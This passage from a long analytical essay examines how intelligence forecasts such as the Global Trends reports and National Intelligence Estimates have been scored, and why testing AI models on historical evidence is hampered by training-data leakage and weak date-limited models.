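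| 2025 | China has the world's second-largest economy by 2025 | It has ranked second since 2010, on World Bank figures | Right, but 15 years late |
| 2035 | A scenario with a pandemic in 2023 | The Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020 at the latest | Too vague |

Four claims are right, two wrong and two too vague, but a different selection could easily change that count. The Washington Times also quoted the 1997 edition's prediction that the central Russian government's loss of authority "will not be easily reversed", and counted it as a miss because Vladimir Putin's government did restore central control. But the prediction was that the change would be hard to reverse, and a reviewer might reasonably decide that it was. Replacing the claim about Saddam with this one would give three right, two wrong and three too vague.

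The correct forecasts also required different amounts of skill. Most of the people who would be alive in 2015 had already been born when the council forecast the world's population, and demographers had long published projections of the total. If the council started from 6.1 billion people in 2000, it expected an increase of 1.1 billion, and the actual increase was about 1.3 billion. This is a good forecast, but a reader could have got a similar one from the United Nations.

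The claim about Saddam needed more judgment, although he would have been 73 in 2010 and long-serving dictators do sometimes fall. The forecast came true because the United States invaded. As when Soviet forces grew in response to American weapons, the outcome is weak evidence of how well the forecasters understood the other country.

The missile forecast gave such a wide range that it was unlikely to be wrong. When the report appeared, China already had about 20 missiles in silos that could reach the United States, which arguably counts as "tens". The prediction that most of the missiles would be mobile was riskier, but the Pentagon's total doesn't show whether it was right, because it combines mobile and silo-based missiles.

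In 2008, China's economy ranked third and was growing far faster than Japan's, which ranked second. Extending the two growth rates would have put China ahead within a few years. The council forecast that China would rank second by 2025. Strictly speaking, this was right, because China still ranked second in 2025, but the timing was less accurate than a simple trend line would have been. This one case fits the academics' finding about speed very well.

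Of the eight, the pandemic scenario has attracted the most praise. It described a pandemic that restricted travel and damaged the world economy. *Φιμώνει τις μυστικές υπηρεσίες ο Τραμπ* (2025), from the Greek news site in.gr, called these warnings perceptive even though the year was wrong. The date was off by three years, but the report did not present the scenario as a prediction and gave it no probability. Epidemiologists had been warning of a pandemic for years, so an estimate of its likelihood would have told officials more than a story about its effects. The story may still have helped them by making them think through what a pandemic would do to trade and travel.

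### The authors' reply

People who wrote the reports object to this kind of grading. David Gordon, a main author of the 2015 edition, told Pavgi that it explored "likely and potential changes" and was never meant as a set of predictions. Burrows compares *Global Trends* to a barometer that helps officials decide how much to worry about the weather ahead, and he hopes such work can "lift policymakers' eyes above the crisis du jour". Horowitz and Tetlock accept a version of this argument. In a passage quoted by the blog Giddy Minds (2012), they write that the exercise has value "even if the results only minimally improve our knowledge of the future", because it brings intelligence officers together with knowledgeable outsiders and makes officials think about the larger picture.

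It is a reasonable aim, but the authors do not always hold to it. Gordon told the same interviewer that "the fundamental thing that we got right" was China's rise. Burrows also admits to "some grim satisfaction in being proved right" about China. If the reports get credit for their successes, they should also lose credit for failures such as Korea. An author who wants readers to judge a report only by how it affects their thinking should not cite its successes in its defence.

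Whether the reports widened officials' thinking can also be tested, but with different evidence. In 2017 the council's parent office said, in a text Intelligence Community News reprinted as *National Intelligence Council releases Global Trends report*, that government planners used the reports extensively and that millions of people read them. Neither claim shows that the reports changed anyone's thinking. Planners might quote a report because it supports what they already intended to do.

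By Burrows's own account, however, the 2020 edition did not widen officials' thinking about China, the subject he and his colleagues considered most important. They opened the report with China and India and put terrorism towards the back, hoping to draw attention to China. It "did not get the attention we had hoped", he writes, from an administration occupied with terrorism and the war in Iraq. He wishes that officials had heeded the warnings about China a decade or more earlier.

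A better test would compare officials who had read a report with similar officials who had not. The council could have given a new edition to a randomly chosen half of a group of incoming planners, and to the rest three months later. Before the second half received it, both groups would list the developments most likely to upset their plans and say what they would do about each. Judges who did not know who had read the report could then compare the answers. They would have to look for changes in the plans, not just longer lists, since anyone can add remote dangers.

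Reviewers could also search old documents to see whether any department changed its budget, stockpiles or exercises after the pandemic scenario appeared in 2017 and cited the report as a reason. Even then, the department might have acted without the report, because other people were giving the same warning. A reviewer with access to drafts and minutes could judge this more easily than one who has only the published plan.

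### The end of the series

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the council that produced the reports. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) justified the decision in a fact sheet, saying that her staff had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and found that it violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards" to spread a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

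Poor analytic method would be a serious fault in any estimate. Conflict with the president's priorities is a separate accusation and not a fault in itself, since analysts write estimates partly to tell a president when those priorities may be mistaken. The fact sheet does not say which standards the draft violated and quotes nothing from it, so outsiders cannot judge either accusation.

The decision drew little notice until the *New York Times* reported on it in late September. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told the newspaper that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's case for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the report had ever served a political agenda. Swanson (2025), in *Gabbard Axes Intel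 Report on Future US Threats*, reports that Gregory Treverton, who led the 2017 edition as chairman of the council, lamented the loss because the work had been "a good exercise in developing tradecraft".

The council survived, and ODNI moved it to its main site. In the spring of 2026, Intelligence Online's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard seeks fresh momentum from World Cup* (2026) reported that the council's chairman had stepped down, leaving it without a leader for the second time in less than a year. Gabbard resigned in June. Officials later told Reuters that the CIA had stopped writing assessments jointly with the council in 2025, which reduced the number of reports that brought the agencies' views together. The Straits Times' *'Little lily pads'*, which carried the story, also included the CIA's reply that it "participates fully" in the council's work.

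Other versions of the story add qualifications. In Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, an intelligence official says the CIA has recently begun to co-author some of the assessments again. The Greek site enikos.gr reports that an ODNI official said the number of assessments remained close to historical levels. Both statements concern the council's work in general, and neither mentions a new *Global Trends*.

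A later administration could restart the series, but not quickly, because staff need months to prepare a report and have usually done most of the work before a new president takes office. Former officials at Stanford's Hoover Institution are drawing up plans to rebuild the intelligence agencies under the next administration. For now, the agencies' main public assessment, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), covers threats "primarily during the next year". ODNI has also told its research agency, which had funded Horowitz and Tetlock's forecasting work, to invest in near-term needs rather than long-term concepts.

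Three of the seven editions have not yet reached their target years. According to The Washington Times's summary, the 2030 edition forecasts that the world's middle class will triple and that Islamist terrorism will almost disappear. A reviewer who wants a fair test could choose the claims and scoring rules now, before anyone knows the outcomes.

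## What is learned when forecasts are scored one by one?

Researchers who have scored intelligence forecasts one by one have found that analysts are good at judging what will happen over the next few months, and that their stated probabilities are largely reliable. Far fewer studies cover forecasts of ten years or more, and their results vary by subject. A score means little unless the researcher reports how many of the forecasts were independent and how well a simple rule would have scored.

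### The first attempts

From 1955 to 1962, the Office of National Estimates and the agencies wrote about 150 "validity studies" comparing NIEs with later events. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, explains that reviewers usually waited 6 to 12 months, then sorted judgments into right, wrong and not yet assessable. They did not count the judgments or publish percentages. Most of the studies concluded that the estimate was broadly correct.

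Some of the reviewers' verdicts look harsh today. In 1956 the agencies had given a somewhat better than even chance of a settlement in Algeria within 12 months. No settlement came, and the reviewers called the estimate incorrect. But if "somewhat better than even" meant 55%, the analysts had also given a 45% chance of no settlement, and one such miss is almost no evidence about their skill.

In 1958 Abbot Smith, then deputy head of the office, reviewed more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union. He found that most of their hundreds of judgments were sound, but he also found three serious failures. The agencies had not foreseen how Soviet policy would change after Stalin's death, the upheavals in Eastern Europe in 1956, or the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955. Smith thought the most important errors came from the same reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc would change. A single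 accuracy score would have hidden this pattern, because three errors among hundreds of judgments barely change the percentage correct.

In 1951, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments of Communist intentions. According to Riehle, it judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect", so 89% of those with a known result were correct. But the committee had completely missed the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the North Korean attack of 1950. Neither failure lowered the score, because a score covers only written forecasts. The committee also admitted wording some judgments so equivocally that it had left itself a wide margin of error.

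### Smith's case against a score

Smith recalls in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that he once thought he could work out a "batting average" for the estimates, but by 1969 he had tried and found it impossible. The office had by then produced 1,200 to 1,500 estimates, which he thought contained at least 25,000 judgments.

Most of these judgments were too easy. Even if 95% proved right, Smith wrote, the analysts would have little to be proud of, like a professional baseball team that had beaten amateurs. A reviewer could instead score just the important judgments, but people disagree about which those are, and importance may become clear only later. If an analyst had written in 1958 that relations between Moscow and Beijing were unlikely to change, probably nobody would have questioned the judgment, but after the two countries fell out it would have ranked among the worst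 errors on record.

Reviewers also cannot check many judgments at all. Analysts may say that a foreign leader is in serious trouble, and if he survives, nobody may ever learn whether he was. Or they may predict how other countries would respond to an action the United States never takes. Other judgments are partly right. If analysts forecast 500 missiles and the true number is 510, few people would call that a mistake, but there is no rule for how large the gap must be to count as one.

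The wording also makes forecasts hard to score. Smith took "probable" to mean a chance of about 60 or 65%, so an estimate that calls an event "probable" is not necessarily wrong if the event doesn't happen. "Possible" and "may" don't specify a probability.

Smith's last objection was that a document can convey a judgment that none of its sentences states. His example was the estimate of 19 September 1962 on Soviet missiles in Cuba. By his account, it never said that the Soviet Union would "probably" not put them there, and its discussion was laboured and inconclusive. But the text as a whole left that impression, and Robert Kennedy later wrote that it had advised the president "without reservation" that there would be no missile base. Smith did not think this reading was altogether wrong.

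### The reply

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) answer these objections one at a time in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. They agree that a single forecast cannot show whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky, but argue that many forecasts together can, just as a poker player who misjudges the odds will win some hands but still lose money over a year.

Recommended measures include the Brier score. For each forecast, the scorer subtracts the stated probability from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

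The Brier score also rewards honesty. An analyst who believes that an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, she can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Under a plain count of hits and misses, she would lose nothing by exaggerating.

Friedman and Zeckhauser respond to Smith's figure of 25,000 judgments by saying that four people, each checking one judgment a day, could have kept up. Four is slightly too few, because 25,000 judgments over 20 years is 1,250 a year, and four people working 250 days a year would check only 1,000. Five people could do it, which is still a tiny staff for an intelligence service.

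Friedman and Zeckhauser accept part of Smith's point about easy judgments. Someone who predicts coin tosses as well as possible scores 0.25, while someone who predicts equally well whether the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace scores about 0.07. The second forecaster is no more skilled, so scorers should compare only analysts who work on similar questions. Friedman and Zeckhauser also suggest that analysts record how important each judgment is when they make it. That would stop anyone from deciding afterwards which judgments were important, but it would not have marked Smith's example as important, because analysts in 1958 would probably have given the sentence about Moscow and Beijing a low priority.

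Since intelligence agencies now define their probability words, scorers can convert many of them into numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide the range from 0 to 100% evenly among the seven terms in a 2007 NIE, which puts "likely" at about 65%. Across 20 studies, people took the word to mean about 69% on average. This difference hardly affects a score, but "may" and "could" are still hard to convert.

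### Turning words into numbers

*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) tested another way to convert vague wording. Lehner and Michelson worked at MITRE, a research organisation. The study used ten documents from 2006 and 2007: the published key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates, on Iraq and on global terrorism, and eight reports from the private firms STRATFOR and Jane's.

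Several people first read each document and judged what probability it implied for each event. The Iraq estimate, for example, said that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Five readers put the implied probability that this would prove true at 80, 85, 75, 85 and 70%, an average of 79%. Wide disagreement would have been evidence that they could learn very little from the sentence.

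Subject experts then judged whether each event had happened. They did not see the forecasts or the readers' numbers, so they could not adjust their verdicts to fit the forecasts. One expert judged the Iraq statement definitely false, and another could not answer, partly because "major driver" is so vague.

The experts could determine whether 144 events had happened. Readers had given 34 of these a probability of about 80%, and 28 of them (82%) happened. They had given another 15 about 60%, and seven (47%) happened. Across all levels, the stated probability and the actual frequency differed by about ten percentage points, so the documents were reasonably well calibrated. They were slightly overconfident, since events happened less often than the wording implied at six of the seven levels with enough cases to measure. The NIEs' results were similar to those of the commercial reports, although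 two documents are too few for a firm comparison.

The researchers had expected to find that analysts greatly overrate their own accuracy, so the contrary result is more believable. But they did not report a baseline, so readers can't tell how much better the documents were than a simple guess.

The method partly answers Smith's objection about context, because the readers judge a sentence after reading the whole document. But they may also read their own opinions into the sentence. In Stastny and Lehner's 2018 study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, five analysts gave their own forecasts and then said what probabilities the intelligence reports implied. By that measure, the reports were less accurate than a prediction market in which intelligence officers bet on events. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence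 community prediction market is more accurate*, objected that the probabilities the five attributed to the reports closely followed their own forecasts. If so, the reports' score partly measured the accuracy of the five analysts' own forecasts. A researcher can avoid this problem by asking the people who write a report for their probabilities as they write it.

### The Canadian forecasts

The Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit attached probabilities to forecasts in the internal versions of its reports, but left the probabilities out of the versions that officials received. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored the forecasts that 15 of the division's analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011.

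The study started with 3,881 judgments. A quarter explained past or current events, and another 15% were conditional. Of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts, 1,943 had a numerical probability, and outside experts could give a clear yes or no to 1,562 of those. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 remained. Even in a unit that tried to be precise, about a third of the unconditional forecasts were left unscored, mostly because the wording or the outcome was unclear.

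The analysts did very well on the remaining forecasts. They put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always giving the overall rate at which the events happened as the probability. Their forecasts also discriminated very well, accounting for 76% of the variation in outcomes. Mandel and Barnes contrast this with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, but those experts answered different questions, so the gap may not be due to skill alone.

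Calibration was good but imperfect. On average, the stated probabilities were 12.7 percentage points away from the actual frequencies, mainly because the analysts were too cautious. Events they called 75% likely happened more often than that. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the probabilities towards 0 and 100% would have reduced the average gap to about 4 or 5 points. But they chose the correction using the same forecasts on which they tested it, and one step changes every 90% to 100%, which allows no chance of being wrong. They warn other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own records.

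Excluding forecasts could have made the analysts look better than they were, so Mandel and Barnes assigned a probability of 50% to every forecast that had no number. The Brier score rose only to 0.097. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. The key judgments did as well as the rest, and Mandel and Barnes found no support for the idea that the analysts succeeded mainly because the questions were easy.

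These forecasts looked only months ahead. Mandel and Barnes sorted the 2014 sample into forecasts of up to six months and forecasts of six months to about a year, and found no difference in discrimination between the two groups. This is useful to an official planning months ahead, but it does not show how well the same analysts would have done over 15 years, when new leaders, wars and inventions have time to change the outcome.

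### Forecasts over years and decades

The agencies' own reviewers had noticed that estimates reaching two or three years ahead did better than those reaching three to ten. Smith called projecting weapon numbers the most precarious kind of estimating, especially beyond two or three years. He thought the agencies were much better at forecasting new types of weapon, and he answered a senator's criticism by listing the most important types.

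| Soviet weapon | What the NIE said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jet medium bomber | 1950: in service in 1952 | 1954 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1954: ready for series production about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest | In service in 1960 |
| Missile defence | 1959: first in service between 1963 and 1966 | 1968 |
| New missile submarine | 1965: perhaps 6 to 12 missiles, with a new missile in 1967–68 | 16 missiles, in service in 1968 |

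Smith concluded that no important new Soviet weapon had appeared in 15 or 20 years without advance notice in an NIE. Like Senator Church's similar claim, this leaves out false alarms. The table also shows how much a forecast's score depends on the scoring rule. The intercontinental missile arrived on the earliest date the analysts thought possible and three years before the date they thought likely, so reviewers could call the forecast either correct or badly late.

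In 2023, Tetlock and several colleagues published a study of still longer-range forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated the probability that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but over the shorter periods they did no better on border changes, where accuracy also fell faster with time. One possible explanation is that a nuclear programme needs reactors, engineers and years of work, which a specialist can follow, while a border may move because a government suddenly falls. But very few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1988, so the specialists' advantage rests on a few events and many cases in which nothing happened.

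For a 2018 study, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti asked experts to judge the accuracy of forecasts from the 1990s about the technology that armed forces would have by 2020. The experts rated overall accuracy as quite high. However, accuracy differed greatly between technologies for gathering and processing information and technologies with physical effects, so the average could mislead someone interested in only one kind.

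Long-range forecasts of technology have an advantage over political ones: a weapon can take more than a decade to develop, so some of what armies will use in 20 years already exists in laboratories. Kott and Perconti's experts also judged the forecasts about two years before the target date, and had to decide what counted as having arrived. The result is therefore little reason to trust a 20-year forecast of whether a government will survive.

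### When ten forecasts are close to one

A study can contain less evidence than its number of forecasts suggests. Suppose an agency projects a rival's forces every year for ten years, and always assumes that the rival wants to replace its weapons quickly. Each projection has a 90% chance of being right if the assumption is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. A reviewer who thinks both cases are equally likely will give each projection a 50% chance.

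If the ten projections were independent, all ten would fail about once in 1,000 cases. But they share the assumption, which has a 50% chance of being false. If it is false, each projection has a 90% chance of failing, and all ten fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The overall chance that all ten fail is therefore about 17%. Ten failures in a row are strong evidence against the assumption, but weak evidence that the analysts are generally incompetent.

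Statisticians can estimate how many independent forecasts such a series is equivalent to. If there are *n* forecasts and the correlation between the results of any two is *r*, the equivalent number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). In this example *r* is 0.64, so ten projections are equivalent to 10 / 6.76, or about 1.5, independent ones. A hundred would be equivalent to less than 1.6, because each new projection tests the same assumption again.

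The overestimates of Soviet force modernization in every NIE from 1974 to 1986 are probably a case of this kind, as are the errors of the 1950s that Smith traced to a reluctance to expect change. The same caution applies to successes. Mandel and Barnes counted a judgment only once if a report repeated it, but two differently worded forecasts about the same government may still depend on one belief about its leader. They calculated the margin of error for their finding of underconfidence as if all 1,514 forecasts were independent, so the true margin is probably wider. A reviewer could group forecasts by country and main assumption, then report the number of groups as well as the number of forecasts.

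### Why "no change" scores so well

A forecaster can also look accurate by predicting that rare events will not happen. In an invented case, four of 200 borders change within 25 years. A specialist lists the ten most fragile borders, and three of the four that change are on the list. In the table, any probability above 50% counts as a forecast of change.

| Forecaster | Borders called correctly | Brier score |
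|---|---|---|
| Gives every border 0% | 98% | 0.0200 |
| Gives every border 2% | 98% | 0.0196 |
| Specialist, giving the ten listed borders 30% and the others 1% | 98% | 0.0155 |
| The same specialist, giving the ten 60% and the others 1% | 96% | 0.0200 |

Anyone who says "no border will change" is right 98% of the time without knowing any geography. The specialist who gives ten borders a 30% chance of changing is no better by that measure, although an official would find her list far more useful. Her Brier score of 0.0155 is better by only 0.0045, and a reader would need the first two rows for comparison to know whether it was impressive. If she gives the same ten borders 60%, her advantage disappears, because that is too high for the seven that don't change.

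The ranking depends partly on the scoring rule. Friedman and Zeckhauser also describe a rule that uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under that rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then occurs gets an infinitely bad score, so forecasting "no change" with complete certainty would rank last.

This problem affects the 2014 Canadian result less. The baseline score of 0.240 implies that either about 40% or about 60% of the events happened, so nobody could have done well by always saying no. A better rule would have been to predict that each government, war and alliance would continue as it was, which would sometimes mean yes and sometimes no. Mandel and Barnes did not test that rule, and it might have been hard to beat over a few months.

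### Accuracy, method and use

Riehle, who spent more than 30 years as an American counterintelligence analyst, treats accuracy as one of three ways to judge analysis, along with whether the analysts followed sound methods and whether their work affected a decision.

Since 2004, American law has required reviews of analytic method. Each year, reviewers at ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, grade a random sample of reports from 0 to 3 on standards such as describing sources, explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. Accuracy is also a standard, but they usually leave it out because it is hard to determine. When they assessed it for a 2016 report, 87% of the agencies' judgments about the future "tested accurate", compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. They also classed 45% of all judgments as unclear.

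Reviewers can grade a long-range estimate's method immediately, but they may have to wait 20 years to learn whether the estimate was right. The grade would be a useful substitute for measuring accuracy if sound method reliably led to accurate forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that nobody can know whether it does until agencies measure both method and accuracy. Riehle cites research showing that different reviewers can give the same report very different grades.

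An accurate and well-argued estimate may still have no effect. In October 1990 the National Intelligence Council forecast that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within a year and break up, with serious ethnic violence. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence in June 1991, and war followed. But senior officials were occupied with the Soviet Union and German reunification, and two who considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia did not accept the conclusion. The estimate also gave officials little to act on, because it said the United States and its allies could not do much to preserve the country's unity.

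A useful warning can also be scored as a miss. Riehle reports that in 2018 the commander of Estonia's defence forces told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job. If the chief warned of an attack and Estonia mobilised, the enemy might decide not to attack. The warning would then look mistaken, although it might have prevented the attack.

Researchers can rarely prove that a report changed a decision. They can more easily test whether it improved its readers' judgment, by asking for their forecasts before and after reading. Stastny and Lehner did this with their five analysts and found that reading the intelligence reports did not, on average, make the analysts' forecasts more accurate.

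## Can AI systems be tested on the evidence that past estimators had?

A researcher could give an AI system the evidence that American analysts had in 1975, ask it the questions they faced, and compare its answers with theirs, a simple baseline and what happened. The researcher could then score a twenty-year forecast in an afternoon. But it seems that no AI system available in 2026 can be tested fairly this way. The most capable systems have learned from text that describes how the Cold War ended, and telling them to ignore it only partly works. Developers have also built language models from old text alone, but these are much weaker, and none of the well-documented ones has training text that ends in 1975.

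### Why telling a model to forget is not enough

A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text and absorbs much of what the text describes. If the text reports an outcome that the model later has to "forecast", researchers call this leakage. In an early test, Sarkar and Vafa (*Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, 2024) asked models to predict events that should not be predictable from the material supplied. They found signs of leakage when models picked election winners from the candidates' biographies.

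In one test, telling AI models to use only what people knew on a chosen date removed only part of the advantage of hindsight. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The answers to 201 questions came out before any model's training text ended, so every model might have absorbed them. The other 276 answers came out after all the training text ended. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them.

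The earlier questions were not much easier, since human forecasters on Metaculus had Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The instruction worked worst on politics and geopolitics, the subjects that intelligence estimates cover, where it closed only 33% of the gap, compared with 91% for business questions. This may be because the training text contains so much about elections and wars.

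Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal the problem. When Li and colleagues asked for written reasoning, models specially trained to reason step by step mentioned forbidden facts only about 1% of the time, yet they had a larger gap than the other models (0.097 against 0.067). *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a stricter check, tried on 2,769 forecasts. Software splits the reasoning into single claims, dates each one and rejects any that are too late. This can keep forbidden facts out of the argument, but the model still chooses which permitted facts to use, and it may favour those that point towards the outcome it learned in training.

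Even slight leakage can greatly improve a score. Suppose a model without leakage would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score is 0.36. If traces of the outcome in its training text move the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that moving halfway to certainty removes three quarters of the error whatever the starting forecast. By their reasoning, leakage helps most when an outcome surprised people at the time and writers covered it heavily afterwards. The Soviet collapse fits both conditions.

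Zhang and Stadie also warn that researchers can mistake ordinary knowledge for leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers came out at least 30 days after the training text ended. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, probably because their knowledge of the situation was fresher. A common test would have wrongly reported this as leakage. The finding weakens one of the comparisons by Li and colleagues, in which a model with later training text scored 0.136 on questions from late 2024 and a model with earlier text scored 0.204. The first model may have scored better because its training text included the answers, or only because it included more news from the weeks before. This distinction hardly matters for a test that places the model in 1975, because everything written after that year is off limits.

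Leakage also seems to matter less in some financial tests. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, found that it had only a modest effect when models predicted share returns from news, although *DatedGPT* (2026) reports a statistically significant advantage for models that had seen the outcome period. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of how models read central-bank statements, found that modern models could recall outcomes, but the study could not establish whether large models recalled more than a small one. These results offer little reassurance about Cold War questions, because people have written far more about the fall of the Soviet Union than about a company's share price on a particular day.

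### Leaks in the evidence and the question

A model that knows nothing about later events can still find the answer in the material a researcher gives it. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used date filters on Google and DuckDuckGo to search for pages from before each of about 390 forecasting questions opened. Google returned at least one page with major information from after that date for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

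One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a 2017 missile database that its editors had updated through 2023. Another question was about a war between the United States and Iran, and the search returned a timeline of their conflicts through 2025 that listed no war. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.24 (lower is better) when it received only pages without leaks of later information, about the same as guessing 50% every time. It scored 0.11 when it received the pages with the worst leaks.

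Researchers therefore need a fixed collection of documents that they have checked for later additions. For the Soviet estimates, they would have to remove modern introductions, editors' notes and archive descriptions, which could mention how a forecast turned out.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a question can also give information away. Asking a model limited to evidence up to 1975 whether the Soviet republics will declare independence by 1991 hints that the possibility is worth asking about. Using the estimators' own questions mostly avoids this problem, because they wrote them without knowing the answers. But picking only the questions that the agencies got badly wrong gives another hint, since a system could do well just by disagreeing with the official view.

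### Models built only from old text

A date-limited language model does not need to forget later events, because its developers train it only on text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model whose training text stops at the end of 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training text stops a year before the First World War. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth report on a workshop they held in Zurich on such models. They also helped create the Ranke-4B family. Developers of models for financial uses have chosen much later dates, as Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) did in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*.

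The table gives each model's size in parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and how much text it was trained on, in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, almost all from Harvard's library books | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B family | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Various dates, 1913–1946 |
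| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | 1930 |
| StoriesLM family | 110 million | Old newspapers | Various dates, 1900–1963 |
| DatedGPT family | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens for each model | Every year, 2013–2024 |
| Kelly and colleagues' series | Up to 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens from the web | Every month, 2013–2024 |

None of these models suits a question from 1975. The latest StoriesLM model's training text ends 12 years too early, and its developer designed the family to analyse text rather than write answers. *NoLBERT* (2025) is probably the nearest in period, but its training text runs from 1976 to 1995, which includes the years it would have to forecast. A suitable model would need a new collection of text, and copyright makes that difficult. Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because American works up to then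 are in the public domain, while much of the work published between 1931 and 1975 is not.

The collection should also include Russian text, since the 1975 analysts relied on Soviet newspapers and military journals. Most existing date-limited models use English, although *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish ones trained on 3.1 billion words from before 1918.

Developers have two main ways of checking for leakage. The first is to measure the probability a model assigns to the description of an event. Luo and colleagues did this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Date-limited models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events from about their cutoff dates onwards, while an ordinary modern model showed no such change. The second is to ask the model what an event was and when it happened. Luo and colleagues put 1,744 such questions to several models. The conversational version of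 talkie correctly explained and dated 34.5% of events from before its cutoff and 0.0% of later ones. For the best version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 6.2% and 0.1%.

Those low figures for later events are weaker evidence against leakage than they look, because a model that can explain only 6% of events from before its cutoff would probably explain few later ones even if its training data covered them. And talkie's developers report that it contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though it passed the strict version of the test. An earlier version could list laws that President Roosevelt signed in the 1930s.

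Later information can enter a model's training in several ways. Luo and colleagues traced one leak, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a library record that dated a volume of a periodical by the year the periodical began instead of the year the volume was printed. Levine and colleagues found that modern transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages. They also used a current AI model to grade talkie's answers during its conversational training, and acknowledge that this shaped talkie's behaviour. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this influence by building the answers in their own conversational training almost entirely from words in the old documents.

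These models are far less capable than current ones. On a test of easy school science questions, talkie got 55.8% right and TypewriterLM 43.3%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about an eighth of talkie's size, got 50.8%, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 77.4%. Part of the gap comes from the tests' modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of common-sense questions in the language of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which narrowed the modern model's lead from 30 points to 14.

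TypewriterLM can also take in only 8,192 tokens at once, perhaps 6,000 words, whereas the supporting volumes of a late-1970s estimate ran to 200 or 300 pages. Models with recent cutoffs compare better. Kelly and colleagues report that theirs come close to ordinary models of similar size on several tests, though those ordinary models are also small. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model that summer at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

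Nobody appears to have scored a date-limited model on long-range political or military forecasts. Most of the published forecasting tests concern share prices. Levine and colleagues measured how improbable descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to talkie. Improbability rose markedly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. This measures how unfamiliar the descriptions are, including their vocabulary, and doesn't test the model's forecasts. In an informal conversation reported in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026*, talkie's answers expressed doubt that there would be a second world war and described a 2026 with steamships.

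### A test on the 1975 missile question

If developers do build a capable model whose training data stops in mid-1975, a researcher could ask it what share of its missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would replace with new types by 1985. The agencies projected over 90% in 1975, and the actual figure was 56%. The researcher would first have to define "new type", because including improved versions of existing missiles could change the figure a great deal.

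The evidence file might contain:

- the number of Soviet missiles and bombers of each type, and when each type entered service
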